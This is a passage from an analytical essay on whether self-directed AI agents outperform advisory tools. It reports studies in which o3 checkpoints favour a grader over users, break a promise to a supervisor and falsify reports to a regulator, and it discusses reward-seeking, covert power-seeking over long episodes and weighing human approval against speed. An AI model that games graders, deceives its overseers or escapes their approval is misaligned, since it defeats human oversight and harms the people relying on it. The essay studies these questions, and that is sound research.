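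On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever authority it conflicted with. The gaps between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on more realistic coding exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

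| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would earn a high score. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. In a simpler example from a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

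To check the method, the team trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for the version trained to please users. The team also applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat for higher scores. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

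This is good evidence that o3's training increased reward-seeking on some tasks. It doesn't describe o3 as OpenAI released it, since the checkpoints had no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

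Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour more quickly if the model already shows it often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common method, in which the model tries each task several times and the training procedure strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average:

Δ*θ* = *κη* × *π* × *Ā*

Here *π* is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is how far those attempts score above average, and *κη* is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Δ*θ* is how much the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) grows with each batch of attempts. A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts and scores 2 above average gains 0.02 × *κη*. One that appears in 20 per cent of attempts and scores only 0.5 above average gains five times as much. A rare but useful behaviour therefore grows slowly at first, then faster as it becomes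 more common.

Varied training can give reward-seeking an advantage over narrower habits. Hard-coding the expected answers may help on programming tests but not on a medical question, whereas working out what the grader will reward may help on both. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, a company that trains one model for many kinds of work will strengthen reward-seeking more than a company that trains a specialist model. The o3 results don't test this, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run and did not vary the range of tasks.

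Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The researchers hope such measurements will give the field a shared way to test the still mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

### Goals that end with the episode

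A reward-seeker that cares only about its current score is a much smaller threat than a system with long-term plans. There is a simple argument that training will produce only the first kind. Reinforcement learning takes place in episodes, each an attempt at a task that ends with a score. Suppose a model has an hour to fix a program and spends ten minutes hiding a copy of itself for later use. Any benefit from the copy comes after the episode ends, so it can't raise the score, and losing ten minutes may lower it. Training should therefore make this behaviour less common.

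In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that training should encourage covert attempts to gain power only if they pay off within a single episode, and that episodes are currently too short for that. But episodes could get longer. A developer who wanted a system to run a six-month battery project might train it on much longer tasks, in which gaining access to more computers early on could raise the final score. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training over long periods does create pressure to seek power, though later training on examples of good behaviour might remove the tendency.

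The other participant replied that training which seems to reward only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones. The first agreed that this could happen, but did not think the possibility justified calling the method doomed.

That seems a fair assessment, because the episode argument is about behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that wanted something for next year might do its best on every task so that developers wouldn't modify it. It would score as high as a model that cared only about scoring well, so training wouldn't favour either. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish them either. Short episodes therefore don't encourage long-term goals, but they don't reliably remove a goal that arose in some other way, such as from imitating human writing.

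In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, but describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent".

### When a means becomes an end

Training can also make a system pursue as an end something that people want only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The battery engineers might reward a system whenever a new cell passes a laboratory test, because they expect cells that pass to last longer. If the system came to pursue passing the test as an end, it would keep choosing cells that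 did well in the test even after customers began returning them.

Only this route to self-direction could give a tool ends of its own. Running a planner in a loop makes it self-directed in means, and following a tool's advice can do the same, but in both cases the system pursues a goal that a person gave it. The late o3 checkpoints often followed the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership, in several kinds of task. Nobody had asked them to, so they came close to supplying their own aim.

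Pleasing the grader may not be a final goal, since a model might do it to get something else. These checkpoints' behavior also changed with their beliefs about the grader, so whoever controlled the grading could still redirect them. The experiments don't show what such a model would pursue if it believed nobody was grading it.

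## Why would a self-directed system outperform one that is not?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why a self-directed system might perform better. First, a self-directed system doesn't wait for people, so it can finish sooner and cost less. Second, it chooses what to study, how long to compute and what to try, so it should learn more than a system that gets only the data people hand it, and should give better answers.

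For anybody who hopes to rely on tools, the argument about learning is more serious than the argument about speed. A careful company could accept a delay if it still got the best advice available, but if Branwen is also right about learning, the advice would be worse as well as slower.

### What approval costs in time

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on the part that gets faster, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

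1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose each cycle of the battery project takes 10 hours. Computers spend eight of those hours simulating designs and analysing data, and engineers spend the other two checking the output and approving the next step, so *p* is 0.8. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, it takes only 0.08 hours, but the cycle still takes 2.08 hours. The project is then about 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast computers couldn't make it more than 5 times faster.

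Without approval, the cycle would consist only of machine work and would get the full 100-fold gain, from 8 hours to 0.08. There are also options in between, because the engineers could let several cycles run and then check them together. Measured against the original 10 hours, the results are:

| Engineers approve | Hours per cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | 0.08 + 2 = 2.08 | 4.8 |
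| Every 10 cycles | 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 | 36 |
| Every 100 cycles | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 | 100 |
| Never | 0.08 | 125 |

Approval therefore takes up a larger share of the cycle as the computers get faster. Dropping it would have shortened the cycle only from 10 hours to 8 with the slow computers, but makes it 26 times shorter with the fast ones. Genewein and colleagues expect the same across the economy, where the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks and the pressure to automate them grows. Branwen adds that at some point it may be worth replacing the person with a system that is worse in many other respects.

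The table makes a generous assumption, which is that engineers can check 10 or 100 cycles in the same two hours they need for one. If ten cycles take ten times as long to check, approving them together saves nothing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model of human effort around this problem. A task consists of *E* small decisions, and the total human effort is

*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*.

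Here *ν* is the fraction of decisions that are new to the system, where a person has to explain what they want. The other three terms are the effort per decision spent checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. A better system makes the terms in brackets smaller, but a task twice as long still needs twice as much human effort unless all four fall to zero. Liang's simulations reproduce this pattern but can't confirm it, because they run on the same assumptions. Liang also lists ways the pattern could fail, such as tests that check the output automatically or a system that learns what its user wants during the job.

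The model also gives a rule for how often people must check. If each step is right with probability *p*, and the engineers want at least a probability *R* that nothing has gone wrong since their last check, the system can take about log *R* / log *p* steps between checks. For *R* = 0.8, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time can take 22 steps, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can take 223. Liang stresses that the number of checks still grows in proportion to the length of the task, and that each further "nine" of reliability takes a lot of engineering. But each nine also makes the interval about ten times longer, which in the battery table raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 36.

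All of this applies only to work that computers can do quickly. If each battery cycle also includes four days of charging and discharging real cells, two hours of approval are about 2 per cent of the total, and removing them makes the project about 2 per cent faster. Branwen's contrasting example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program could make the firm more than twice as fast, and it would lose to rivals who had removed the person. The danger of removing the person is that people may not be able to respond in time when something breaks, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost money faster than its staff could work out what their software was doing.

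A company can also offset some of the delay by running many projects at once, so that its computers work on one battery while engineers consider another. But this doesn't finish any single project sooner, and every approval still takes somebody's time.

### What approval is worth

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) responds to the complaint that people are a bottleneck by arguing that speed is only one part of a system's value. For many complex tasks, a short delay is acceptable if human input makes success much more likely. The paper recommends that systems do most subtasks alone and involve people at critical points, and it predicts that the best amount of human involvement will shrink as AI improves.

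The strength of this reply depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a battery cycle succeeds 90 per cent of the time with approval and only 20 per cent of the time without it. In 10 hours, the system that waits for approval completes 4.8 cycles, of which about 4.3 succeed. The system that doesn't wait completes 125, of which 25 succeed. If a failed cycle is just a bad simulation that can be thrown away, the faster system does far better, provided it can tell its successes from its failures. If one failed cycle in a hundred ruins a production line, it does worse, because it fails 100 times in those 10 hours.

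The reply also assumes that people check the steps they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that they do under current designs. A user who must answer request after request develops what they call approval fatigue and stops reading closely. The more work the system does, the less its user knows about the details, and the less prepared the user is for the rare decision that matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factory automation in 1983.

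Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of the individual commands it asks about. The company then hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and adding the testers' judgment would have stopped only six more.

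Anthropic sells the product and wanted to stop asking for approval by default, so it had a stake in the result. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they may have been more careless than a programmer with a live database. Still, the difference is so large that approving every command doesn't seem worth the effort, even for safety.

The same data support a better argument for keeping people involved. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people think harder about one large decision than about a hundred small ones. If so, a company that asks its engineers for approval less often could work faster and get more useful approvals. But a plan only predicts what the system will do, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced programmers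 already treat it as a "faithful proxy" for the actions that follow. They conclude that developers should redesign oversight around what people can pay attention to, with deliberate pauses and better displays, whereas Anthropic concluded that a program should do most of the checking.

Among Anthropic's business customers, those who use the automated check submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than those who don't. This happens to match the gain Amdahl's law predicts from removing approvals that take a fifth of the time, as they did in the battery project before its computers got faster. But keen users may be more likely both to switch approval off and to submit a lot of code, so the change may explain only part of the difference.

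Chess suggests how a human check can become less valuable. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. Branwen describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves, and players improved the results considerably by choosing between them. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which made it easy to improve the programs and to see the humans' errors. In battery design, people may still know things that the system doesn't, such as which supplier tends to exaggerate.

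### Ten chosen tests or a thousand random ones

Branwen's argument about learning depends on some data being much more informative than others. The standard illustration is active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled with the right answers. These labels are often the expensive part.

Suppose fast charging damages a certain kind of battery cell below some temperature and is harmless above it. The manufacturer wants a rule that predicts the damage and is wrong in about one case in 1,000. To get each label, "damaged" or "healthy", the laboratory charges a cell at some temperature and takes it apart. If it picks temperatures at random, it needs about 1,000 labels, because the damage threshold could lie anywhere between the warmest damaged cell and the coldest healthy one, and random tests narrow that gap slowly.

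A program that chooses its tests can put 1,000 possible temperatures in order and start with the middle one. If the cell tested at that temperature is damaged, so are all the colder ones, and the program can skip them. If it is healthy, so are all the warmer ones, and the program can skip those instead. Each test halves the number of temperatures left, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about 10 tests are enough.

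The number of labels needed to reach an error of *ε* generally grows in proportion to 1/*ε* if the examples are random, and to log(1/*ε*) if the system chooses them. For an error of one in a million, that would be roughly a million random labels or 20 chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact result for this kind of problem: log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels can match what any ordinary method achieves with *m* random ones.

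In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta proves that for some other problems, every strategy needs about as many labels as random choice does. Suppose the cells are damaged only in one narrow band of temperatures, which covers a thousandth of all cases and could be anywhere. A healthy cell then rules out only its own band, so even the best program has to test about 500 bands to have an even chance of finding the right one. If the band covered a tenth of all cases, about ten random tests would probably hit it, and the program could then find its edges by halving. How much choosing helps depends on the unknown answer, so a developer can't always predict the benefit.

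Noise is another difficulty. Two identical cells may age differently, and one misleading result in the temperature search would make the program continue in the wrong half of the range. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, points out that most guarantees for active learning assume little noise and simple rules. Zhu's own method keeps the very large savings without assuming little noise, but does so by letting the program decline to answer in uncertain cases, with a set penalty each time.

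The halving method also requires each test to finish before the next can be chosen. If damage takes 40 days to show, ten tests in a row take 400 days, while a laboratory with 1,000 test stations could run all the random tests at once and finish in 40 days. Using earlier results to choose each test saves cells and money, but it saves time only when tests are quick or equipment is limited.

### A fixed program can choose the tests

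The temperature search does what Branwen recommends, since the program chooses what it will learn from. But its only rule is to test the middle of the remaining range. That rule takes no account of what might happen in the world after the search ends, and it works just as well if an engineer approves each of the ten tests. So this kind of active learning needs no goals about the world, and little or no self-direction.

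Real battery research supports this. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) wanted to know which of 224 ten-minute charging schedules would make a battery last longest. Their equipment could test 48 batteries at a time, and wearing out one battery took about 40 days, so testing every schedule three times would have taken about 560 days.

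They stopped each test after 100 charges, which took four days, and used a simple statistical model to predict how long the battery would have lasted. An algorithm then chose the next 48 tests, favouring charging schedules for which the predicted battery life was either long or very uncertain. After four rounds and 16 days, it had identified a group of long-lasting schedules without testing 117 of the 224. The best schedules kept the current nearly constant, although most published advice was to reduce it as the battery fills.

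Choosing what to test accounts for only part of this 35-fold saving. A factor of 10 came from stopping the tests early, which any fixed plan could also have done. The remaining factor of 3.5 came from running four rounds of tests instead of the 14 that the full plan needed.

*Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to new battery designs. One component picks the prototypes with the least certain predictions, a second works out their physical properties from the first 50 charges, and a third predicts their lifetimes from old public data on much smaller cells. The loop needed only 51 per cent of the prototypes to predict average lifetimes to within about 7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would cut evaluation from 1,333 days to 33, on assumptions they describe as conservative. They call the three components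 agents, but the components do the same jobs in the same order every time.

If laboratory equipment runs each batch as soon as such a program chooses it, the program is self-directed in means, within narrow limits. It can choose among 224 schedules, but it can't decide that inspecting the factory would be more useful than testing schedules. Engineers could have approved each of Attia and colleagues' rounds with a total delay of a few hours over 16 days. LawZero's predictor could help choose tests in the same way.

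Much of Branwen's other evidence concerns choices even further from the outside world. Neural networks work better when they can give more weight to some parts of their input, a technique called attention, or use more computing steps on hard questions. Developers also get better networks when programs search for good settings and designs. Branwen treats all these choices as actions and concludes that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment.

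That may be so, but it defines "agent" so broadly that almost every modern language model counts as one, including a model that only answers questions. These results are a good reason to let programs make choices inside their own calculations, but they don't show that a system must book the laboratory without asking. The argument needs cases in which the system has to act on the world to learn, and Branwen gives some.

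### What AlphaGo learned by playing

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the first to beat a top professional at Go, a board game with more possible positions than a computer can search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how its networks learned partly from records of human expert games and partly from games against itself. According to Branwen, the human records brought AlphaGo to professional level, and self-play took it beyond any human player because it led to positions and tactics that the records didn't contain.

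DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it started from the rules and random play, learned only by playing itself, and beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0. It evidently needed practice but not what people had learned about Go.

AlphaGo could not have practised this way if a person had had to approve each move, so it is evidence that unsupervised action can produce abilities that imitation doesn't. Go made such practice easy, however, because the program had a perfect copy of the game, losing did no harm, and the winner was never in dispute. The battery manufacturer has no simulator that good, so some of its practice would use up real cells and take months.

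A system that acts alone during training also doesn't have to act alone when it is used. AlphaGo trained by acting alone, but the trained program could recommend moves to a person who placed the stones, as happened for much of its famous match. Developers can therefore train a system by letting it act in a simulation and then sell it as a tool. This gives up the time saved by acting alone, and there is again a risk that the training leaves the tool with goals, but the tool keeps most of what the system learned.

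### Why other people's records can mislead

Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of what they did rarely show a system how to act after one. Branwen's example is the ladder in Go, a chase in which the fleeing stones will be captured unless another stone lies in their path. Good players don't run when the ladder is lost, so a network trained only on their games may not have learned how to respond when someone does. Similarly, battery engineers don't operate cells far outside their limits, so their files contain little about what to do once a cell is there.

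This problem gets worse as tasks get longer, as Branwen notes, citing a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in situations the experts encountered. Over 100 steps, it should make about 0.1 mistakes on average if it can always recover. But if its first mistake puts it in a situation the experts never encountered, and it gets every later step wrong too, the average is about 5. At first, this average grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long leads to about four times as many mistakes.

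A system that practises will get into these situations and find out what works. Engineers can also address the problem by following a tool's suggestions on a test rig, watching where they lead, and adding the right response to its training data whenever it goes wrong. The records then cover the tool's own mistakes as well as the experts', and a person still carries out every step. But this is slow, and it may be unworkable for a task with thousands of quick steps.

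Practice also helps only when there is some feedback along the way. Branwen imagines a robot arm that needs a long sequence of precise movements to grip an object. If there are ten movements with ten options each, and only one sequence works, a random attempt has a one in 10 billion chance of success. If the robot could tell after each movement whether it had been right, it would need at most 100 tries. With no feedback until the final grip, letting the robot act freely would hardly help. Branwen says a program that explores the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge* crudely "might as well not be an agent", because the game gives so few rewards.

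### An agent can always behave like a tool

Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof, which doesn't depend on these examples. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to communicate. When acting would help, the agent can act and do better, so it can always match or beat a tool.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *J*(*π*) how well policy *π* performs. Then

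max over *A* of *J*(*π*) ≥ max over *T* of *J*(*π*),

since the best of a larger set can't be worse than the best of a smaller set inside it. This is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and nobody can buy either. A developer gets whatever policy training happens to find. Branwen acknowledges part of this. His agent needs enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and enough time for exploration to pay for itself. He also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and grants that it can take more computing power and more work to set up.

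More options can make the search harder. If a system has to try each option ten times to judge it, 10 options take 100 trials and 10,000 options take 100,000. Zhu confirms that classic exploration methods scale badly in this way, and develops others whose requirements don't grow with the number of options, in some cases by aiming at an easier standard than the best action. Zhu also proves that not knowing how complicated the problem is hurts a system that sees only the results of its own actions much more than one that learns from labelled examples. So when data is limited, a tool with few options may well outperform an agent with many.

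Errors also make the policy a developer gets worse than the best one. An ideal agent never takes an action that does more harm than good. Suppose a real agent doing the battery engineers' work gains the manufacturer €120,000 per project, compared with €100,000 for a tool, but has a 1 per cent chance each time of wrecking equipment worth €5 million. The expected loss is €50,000, which reduces the agent's expected gain to €70,000. The proof still holds, because some agent would have avoided the accident, but the manufacturer can't identify that agent in advance. If an automated check stopped 89 per cent of the accidents, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, the expected loss would fall to €5,500 and the agent would again be worth more than the tool. Better safeguards can therefore change which system is worth more, even if neither becomes more capable.

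The proof also has a subtler flaw. It assumes that a policy is worth the same whichever set it comes from, so that an agent that happens not to act is as good as a tool that can't act. But they are different to a user. The manufacturer may gladly give a tool its complete factory records, since the worst the tool can do is give bad advice. Before giving the same records to a system that could change machine settings or send the records to a stranger, it would want to test, restrict and watch that system, which costs money even if the system never misbehaves. Outsiders can also exploit abilities that the owner hoped would stay unused. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. They succeeded 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to its user's computer, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time,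 on average, against Anthropic's latest models without their extra safeguards. A good enough agent can evidently resist most such attacks, but a tool that can't send anything doesn't need that ability.

Finally, the manufacturer's alternative to an agent is a tool together with engineers, who can also act and who know things the agent doesn't. An agent could match that combination only if it could tell when to ask the engineers. This suggests a better version of the proof, in which a system that can choose when to ask for approval can do at least as well as one that must always ask. This version has the same weakness, because the system has to recognise the steps on which it needs help, and those are often the steps it understands least.

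### Means and ends

Branwen's conclusion about self-direction in means holds for a large class of work. When steps are quick and numerous, feedback is clear and mistakes are easy to undo, as in much of programming, a system that waits for approval is many times slower, and one that can't practise may never become as good. The advantage is small when each step takes days, as in tests of how batteries age, and self-direction may be a disadvantage when a single error is ruinous. The argument that self-direction helps a system learn is weaker than the argument that it makes the system faster, because fixed programs can make many of the useful choices and training can supply much of the practice before anyone uses the system.

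None of these comparisons supports self-direction in ends, because they all assume a measure of success that somebody else chose, such as fewer failures, more accurate predictions or a won game. A system with a final goal of its own would go through the battery cycle no faster, and it would do worse by the engineers' measure whenever its goal conflicted with theirs. A system that liked to learn for its own sake might explore more widely, but developers can reward exploration as a means, as Branwen notes that some researchers have proposed. If the system kept testing cells after answering the engineers' question, it would waste them.

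A system with no goal of its own can still be very effective at moving people towards a goal they didn't choose. YouTube's recommender pursued a goal set by the company. It once recommended videos by predicting which one a viewer would watch next, but YouTube then switched it to reinforcement learning, which also takes account of what viewers do later. Branwen quotes the lead developer, who called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

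## What do measurements of current AI systems show?

A good test of the competition claim would give one model the same job several times and change only how much it may do on its own. In the battery project, one version of the model would suggest steps for the engineers to carry out. A second would carry out its own steps but wait for approval each time, and a third wouldn't wait. A fourth would run only the tests the engineers chose, so that the experimenters could separate the value of the model's choices from that of its speed. All four would have the same budget and laboratory. The experimenters would record how long each project took and how long the batteries lasted.

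Researchers designed the best-known measurements of current AI systems to answer other questions, such as how hard a task a model can finish or how often it cheats. These measurements test self-directed systems without comparing them to tools that aren't self-directed. One recent study comes closer to making that comparison, because it holds nearly everything fixed except who chooses the next step.

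### Who chooses the next experiment?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from running them. It has eight research tasks of the kind AI developers face, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher" chooses an experiment and describes it in words. A "Coder", which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the results. The Researcher can be a model or a person, and the Coder isn't told which. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

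Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measured how efficiently each Researcher used the processor. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model would be twice as efficient. They also ran a version in which a single agent chose the experiments and wrote the code.

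| Who chose the experiments | Who wrote and ran the code | Efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The best expert on each task | Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) |
| Opus 4.8 | A separate Opus 4.8 agent | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) |
| Opus 4.8 | The same agent | 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80) |

Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of processor time to match a result that took the expert 40. Its attempts also cost less, averaging $282 against $9,123 for the experts, mostly because of the experts' salaries.

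This is good evidence that a model can choose subgoals better than specialists when a quick score shows whether each choice worked, but it doesn't show that the model has to act without approval. An expert could have read each of Opus 5.5's proposals before the Coder ran it, and the efficiency figure would barely have changed, because it counts only the hours when the processor is busy. If an attempt involved 30 experiments and the expert spent half an hour on each proposal, approval would add no processor time, but it would add 15 hours to the schedule, which would matter to a company in a hurry.

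The study also didn't include an expert advised by Opus 5.5, since the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. There is some reason to think such a pair would do well. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An expert who had to approve its experiments could have asked it to repeat them.

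The advantage may also depend on having a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote a vaguer version that told the model its work would be scored but not how, and gave it no scores along the way. This is more like the battery manufacturer's high-level goal. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, though with so few tasks neither fall was statistically significant. The experts never tried the vaguer versions and might have done worse on them too. Both models clearly chose a subgoal in almost every attempt, by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

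Very little of what the models did was original. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this is not evidence for keeping people in charge. But it suggests that freedom to explore has not yet led these systems to the kind of discovery that AlphaGo made by playing itself.

### One agent or several roles

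The comparison with a single agent bears on the dispute between Drexler and Ngo about whether complex work divides neatly. When one Opus 4.8 agent chose the experiments and another ran them, they did about as well as a single agent that did both. The pair was 1.05 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so dividing the work might have reduced efficiency by nearly a third or raised it by about two thirds.

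Ngo would expect an integrated system to do better because it doesn't have to pass its understanding from one part to another. The single agent could read its own code and logs, while the Researcher had only the Coder's reports, but this access gave the single agent no measurable advantage. It did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the scores. However, it cost $101 per attempt, compared with $190, and a company paying for thousands of attempts might choose it for that reason alone.

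No person approved anything in either version, so both were self-directed as whole systems. The result supports Drexler's view that developers can divide work into roles, but it doesn't show how well the roles would perform with engineers between them.

Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments bears on Branwen's argument that a system benefits from choosing how long to compute. Normally, the model could sit idle while an experiment ran. A modified scaffold made Opus 5.0 keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the experiment had finished. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. The model was 1.38 times as efficient with this change, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. The total cost rose by 53 per cent. If the gain is real, a simple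 rule in the scaffold was better than the model's own judgement for determining when to stop thinking.

### People who take advice from AI

The experts in *TasteVal* chose the experiments and left the coding to AI. A tool such as Karnofsky's would instead make proposals and leave the decisions to a person. There is older evidence on how well this arrangement works.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. In most of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who is worse at the task than the AI has to know when to defer to it,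 which may be as hard as doing the task.

These experiments are closer to a clean test than most later work because they compare a machine whose answers a person must approve with one that needs no approval. But they were published between 2020 and 2023 and mostly concerned single decisions, such as approving a diagnosis, which is different from approving one step of a six-month project.

If the pattern carries over to longer work, human approval will lose its value first on tasks the machine already does better than the person, such as chess or, in the Claude Code trial, spotting dangerous commands. Opus 5.5's lead over the experts in *TasteVal* suggests that choosing experiments on short, easily scored problems may soon be another such task, if it isn't already. The pooled average is less useful for judging cases where a person decides only what the project should achieve and leaves those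 choices to the system.

### How hard a task can a system finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, runs the most widely quoted measurement of how long a task AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

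METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time the system spends on it. The horizon is therefore not how long a system can work by itself, although people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would need several attempts. Much of that speed advantage would be lost if a person had to approve every step.

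The systems that METR tests choose their own steps and carry them out, so long horizons show that systems that are self-directed in means can do difficult work. The results don't show that other systems couldn't, because METR has no version of the test in which the model only advises a programmer, who runs its code and pastes back the error messages. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Most of these improvements would also make the model a better adviser.

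A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for work that nobody checks. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99 per cent on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real failures are less evenly spread. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who could recognise the hopeless tasks in advance would do more good by taking over those tasks than by approving every step of every task.

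The horizons are uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as they differ between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

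Evidence on models without tools is more limited. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. The ability to act could account for much of the recent progress, but the gap could also reflect how developers train their models rather than a limit on what models can do without tools. Epoch AI points out that developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on set-ups without tools, and that there is too little early data to detect a change with confidence. A fair comparison would need two models with equal amounts of training, one trained to act and the other to advise.

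### Work that is hard to score

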